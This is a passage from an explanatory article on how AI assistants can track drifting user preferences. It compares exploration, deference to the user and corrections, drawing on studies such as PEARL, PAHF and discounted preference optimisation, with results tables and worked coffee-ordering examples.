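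A confidence threshold doesn't account for how much is at stake. In the tests, a correct guess was worth 1 point for an animal and 10 for a disease. If an agent is 90 per cent sure and one question would settle the matter, the answer is worth 0.1 points for the animal and 1 point for the disease. If asking deducts 0.5 points, only the question about the disease is worth asking. But this method values each task separately, so if preferences drifted, an agent using it would wait too long to ask, like the assistant that asks every 28 periods instead of every 12.

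### Why speed affects exploration and deference differently

In the coffee example, faster drift always means the assistant should ask more often, because the order's value can drift without limit. Many preferences instead vary around a stable average. When these drift quickly, exploring becomes less valuable and deferring becomes more valuable.

Suppose the value to a user of ordering coffee varies around an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the assistant knows this. If it always orders the coffee, it will be wrong about 16 per cent of the time. If it knew the current value before each order, it would gain 0.083 on average. It can get some of this gain from an answer the user gave one order earlier, but it can get the rest only by letting her decide now.

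| Correlation between one order's value and the next | Gain from the old answer at the next order | Extra gain from letting the user decide then | Total gain from one answer over all later orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.002 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.079 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 0 |

If a question again carries a penalty of 0.01, the assistant should explore but rarely defer when the correlation is 0.99, which corresponds to about half a year of drift in the broad values measured by the Dutch panel. One answer is worth 2.2 over the orders that follow, while letting the user decide the next order adds only 0.002. At a correlation of 0.5, an answer collected for later use is worth less than the penalty for asking. The exploration budget should therefore be zero, as it would be under predictive sampling, but the assistant should let the user decide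 every order.

If the penalty for asking a question is more than 0.083, asking isn't worthwhile even when the old answer is useless. The assistant should then order the coffee every time, even though that will be wrong about one time in six.

### Exploring after a surprise

A fixed interval requires an estimate of how fast preferences drift. An assistant could instead explore when its predictions start to fail. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, developed such a method at Amazon Web Services and published it in November. It chooses among several responses to a user's prompt and sees her rating only for the one it shows. A small neural network predicts the ratings, and the method picks the response with the highest value of

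μ + γ · ε · σ.

Here μ is the predicted rating, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and γ sets the overall strength of exploration. The term ε is a running average of recent errors in predicting this user's ratings. The latest error gets 70 per cent of the weight, so after a long run of errors of 0.1, a single error of 0.6 raises ε to 0.45. When predictions are accurate, ε is small and PEARL nearly always picks the response with the highest predicted rating.

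PEARL also forgets selectively. In ordinary methods of this type, more evidence can only reduce uncertainty. When a prediction's error exceeds the running average, PEARL raises the uncertainty again, but only for responses with similar features. A user who starts to prefer detailed explanations still cares about accuracy, so PEARL should keep using the evidence about accuracy.

The main test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 real people rated responses from 21 language models. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy kept 5,011 exchanges in which a person gave four responses clearly different ratings, and trained the network on half of each person's exchanges. They then simulated drift by reversing all the ratings of 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the people, so that the responses these people had liked most became the ones they liked least. The table shows average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, after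 ten passes through the remaining exchanges.

| People with reversed ratings | PEARL | Greedy | Fixed-rate exploration | Random choice | No further learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.684 | Not reported | 0.554 | 0.664 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.639 | 0.548 | 0.604 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.610 | 0.542 | 0.541 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.480 |

The greedy method kept learning but always picked the response with the highest predicted rating. Fixed-rate exploration gave uncertainty the same weight for every user, regardless of how well it predicted their ratings. PEARL did better than both whenever some ratings had been reversed. When preferences were stable, exploring barely lowered PEARL's score, which was 0.003 below the greedy method's, a difference that was not statistically significant and is unlikely to exceed 0.005.

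Most of the recovery came from continuing to learn. With half the people's preferences reversed, learning from new ratings raised the average by 0.060 over the frozen model, even without deliberate exploration. Fixed-rate exploration added 0.009, adjusting the rate to each user's errors added 0.006, and selective forgetting added another 0.025.

PEARL's lead also took time to appear. After one pass through the exchanges, the greedy method was ahead by 0.013 when a quarter of the people had reversed their preferences, and the two were about level when half had. PEARL was clearly ahead at that point only when three-quarters had. The later passes reused the same exchanges, which a real assistant can't do with its user.

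The reversals were partial because they affected only some people. The test reversed all of those people's ratings, so it didn't include a user who changes one taste and keeps the others, which is the case that motivated selective forgetting.

It showed that forgetting everything at the same rate can be worse than not forgetting. When preferences reversed for half the people, sliding windows scored between 0.544 and 0.560, hardly better than random choice. Each person had only about three exchanges, so the windows discarded scarce evidence that was still correct for half the people.

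Uniform forgetting works better when there is plenty of recent evidence and everyone's preferences change together. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) added it to direct preference optimisation, a common way to train a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. Their version gives older comparisons exponentially less weight. At one setting they used, a comparison counts half as much as a new one after about 14 time steps and a tenth as much after 45.

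Son and colleagues simulated gradual drift by blending survey answers from the United States into those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. Their method, which discounts older answers, predicted more than 60 per cent of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55 per cent for standard training. They also simulated sudden drift by switching from one automatic rating model to another. The gap reached about 20 points when the switch came late and changed most preferences, but the two methods did equally well when nothing changed. Discounting only changes how training uses existing answers, so developers still have to collect new ones, and the model stays fixed until they retrain it.

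### When variety replaces exploration

An assistant may not need to explore deliberately if its options keep changing. In PRISM, each exchange offered different responses, so even the greedy method kept trying new ones. After half the people's preferences were reversed, the method recovered to 0.601, well above random choice.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy removed this variety in a second test with ten simulated users and a fixed list of ten options. After training, they reversed every user's preferences completely. PEARL soon reached an average reward of 0.848, compared with 0.795 for fixed-rate exploration and 0.776 for random choice. The greedy method scored 0.711 because it kept choosing the options it had rated highest before the reversal and learned nothing about the others.

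So natural variety can replace much of the deliberate exploration, but it didn't replace all of it in PRISM. PEARL's lead over the greedy method was larger when the available responses differed more from one another. A news feed with new stories every day probably needs little deliberate exploration, while the e-mail assistant needs more because it has only two styles and always uses one of them.

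PEARL also depends on prediction errors to trigger exploration. If a neglected option improved while the favourite stayed as good as before, PEARL's predictions would remain accurate and little would prompt it to explore.

Yes-or-no feedback causes the opposite problem. If a user accepts 70 per cent of drafts, even a perfect prediction of 0.7 is off by 0.42 on average, because each draft scores either 0 or 1. PEARL would treat each rejection as a surprise and add uncertainty that the evidence doesn't justify. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy leave this kind of feedback to future work.

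They also didn't test drift that never ends, which they consider unrealistic. In their test of gradual change, the preferences of three-quarters of the people changed over the first three passes and then stayed fixed. The greedy method was ahead while preferences were changing, by 0.664 to 0.648 in the first pass, but PEARL finished ahead by 0.641 to 0.605. The result suggests that exploring during a change can improve performance once preferences settle, but it doesn't show whether PEARL would do better if they never settled.

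### Questions before acting and corrections afterwards

PEARL learns from ratings and never asks a question. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, combined questions with corrections in a system called PAHF, published in February. It keeps short notes about each user and follows three steps:

1. It looks up notes relevant to the request, and asks the user if they don't settle what she wants.
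2. It acts on the notes and any answer.
3. If she says the action was wrong, it rewrites an old note or adds a new one.

For example, the system asks a user her favourite drink and records herbal tea. Later she comes to prefer coffee. The note still looks clear, so the system brings tea without asking and learns of the change only when she corrects it.

Liang and colleagues tested the system with simulated users in two settings. In the first, a language model played 40 people who asked a household robot to fetch or put away objects. In the second, 20 shoppers wanted products with particular features. A language model answered questions for them, and fixed rules judged the purchases and identified any unacceptable feature.

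The agent first learned each user's preferences and took a test without feedback. Liang and colleagues then changed the preferences, let the agent learn again and gave it another test. They compared the full system with an agent that had no memory and with agents that received only answers or only corrections. The table shows the percentage of test tasks each agent completed correctly.

| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
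|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. It had recorded its notes with confidence, so it saw nothing unclear and rarely asked again. It failed less badly in shopping, where it reached 56 per cent after the change but still trailed the agents that received corrections. When corrections were available, asking questions as well added only 0.5 points to the household result after the change, which could be chance. Questions mainly helped by preventing early mistakes, before the agent had any notes.

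Liang and colleagues also proved that corrections are necessary under certain conditions. Suppose there are two actions and the user's preference switches at an unknown, random time during 1,000 tasks. An agent that never learns of its mistakes will make at least 250 on average, while an agent that learns the right action from its first mistake after the switch will make only that one.

However, the proof assumes that the agent asks questions only when its information seems unclear. An assistant that asked again every 12 periods would discover the switch without being corrected. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant shouldn't wait until it feels unsure to ask, not that questions can't detect drift. An old note can look as clear as a new one, so each note needs a date, and the assistant's confidence in it should fall as it ages.

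The simulated users were also unusually helpful. In the proof, they correct every mistake and always reveal the right action. Real users may leave a tolerable mistake uncorrected or give a wrong correction. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback.

### Watching instead of asking

The strongest argument against regular questions is that an assistant can often learn enough by watching. In the coffee example, suppose the assistant also gets a rough indication of the order's value in every period, perhaps from how quickly the user finishes the bag. If m is 1 and only the next order counts, asking is never worthwhile, even when the indication has a typical error of 3.3. That is more than 13 times the typical error left by a direct answer, but many rough observations can replace an occasional accurate one. If answers also serve later orders,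 the observations have to be more accurate to make asking unnecessary.

This works only if the observations track the preference and their errors cancel out. A user might finish the bag quickly because guests drank it. If that happened often, the assistant would become increasingly confident in a wrong estimate. Behaviour also reveals little about options the user never sees.

Conversations may contain evidence that a preference has changed, but the evidence may be too indirect for an assistant to use. In HorizonBench, a test by Li and colleagues with 360 simulated users, every model was less accurate when given only selected parts of the conversation history, whether they were chosen by relevance or by date. Using a dedicated memory system worked no better than providing the full history. These results suggest that asking the user after a major life event is better than searching the same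 conversations more thoroughly.

### The cost of asking

Frequent questions can bother users more than the assistant helps them. If a period in the coffee example is a day, an assistant that tracks 20 such preferences and asks about each every 12 days will ask more than 600 questions a year. Liang and colleagues allowed at most one question per task to avoid overburdening users, though they note that this limit made some shopping tasks harder.

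When later orders count, raising the assumed penalty for each question from 0.01 to 0.05 lengthens the best interval for m = 1 only from 12 to 18 periods, so the assistant asks a third fewer questions. It could save more by asking about several preferences at once, or by starting with those that have the most at stake.

Questions also have to be informative. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), language models tend to ask safe, generic questions unless training rewards them for reducing uncertainty. "Are you still happy with your coffee?" may get a polite yes from someone who would now prefer tea. Offering a choice of coffee or tea would reveal more for about the same effort.

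One person may also have to answer several agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this situation in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* and count the interruption, the effort of answering and the delay separately. Each agent can ask, search existing records or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since it can work while it waits. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first, in which case the person has been interrupted but doesn't have to reply.

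Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose the records have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, and each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17 per cent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10 per cent chance. At some point, the agent should stop searching and ask.

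The agents can't set priorities separately, because which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting. Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 per cent below that of three common rules for when to ask.

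The model assumes that any answer found in the records is correct, which is risky when preferences drift. An assistant should treat a record like an answer of the same age. In the coffee example with m = 1, if the assistant finds a clear statement from ten periods ago, asking again would gain less than 0.001 on the next order, so it can rely on the record. If the statement is 50 periods old, asking again would gain about 0.03, three times the cost of asking.
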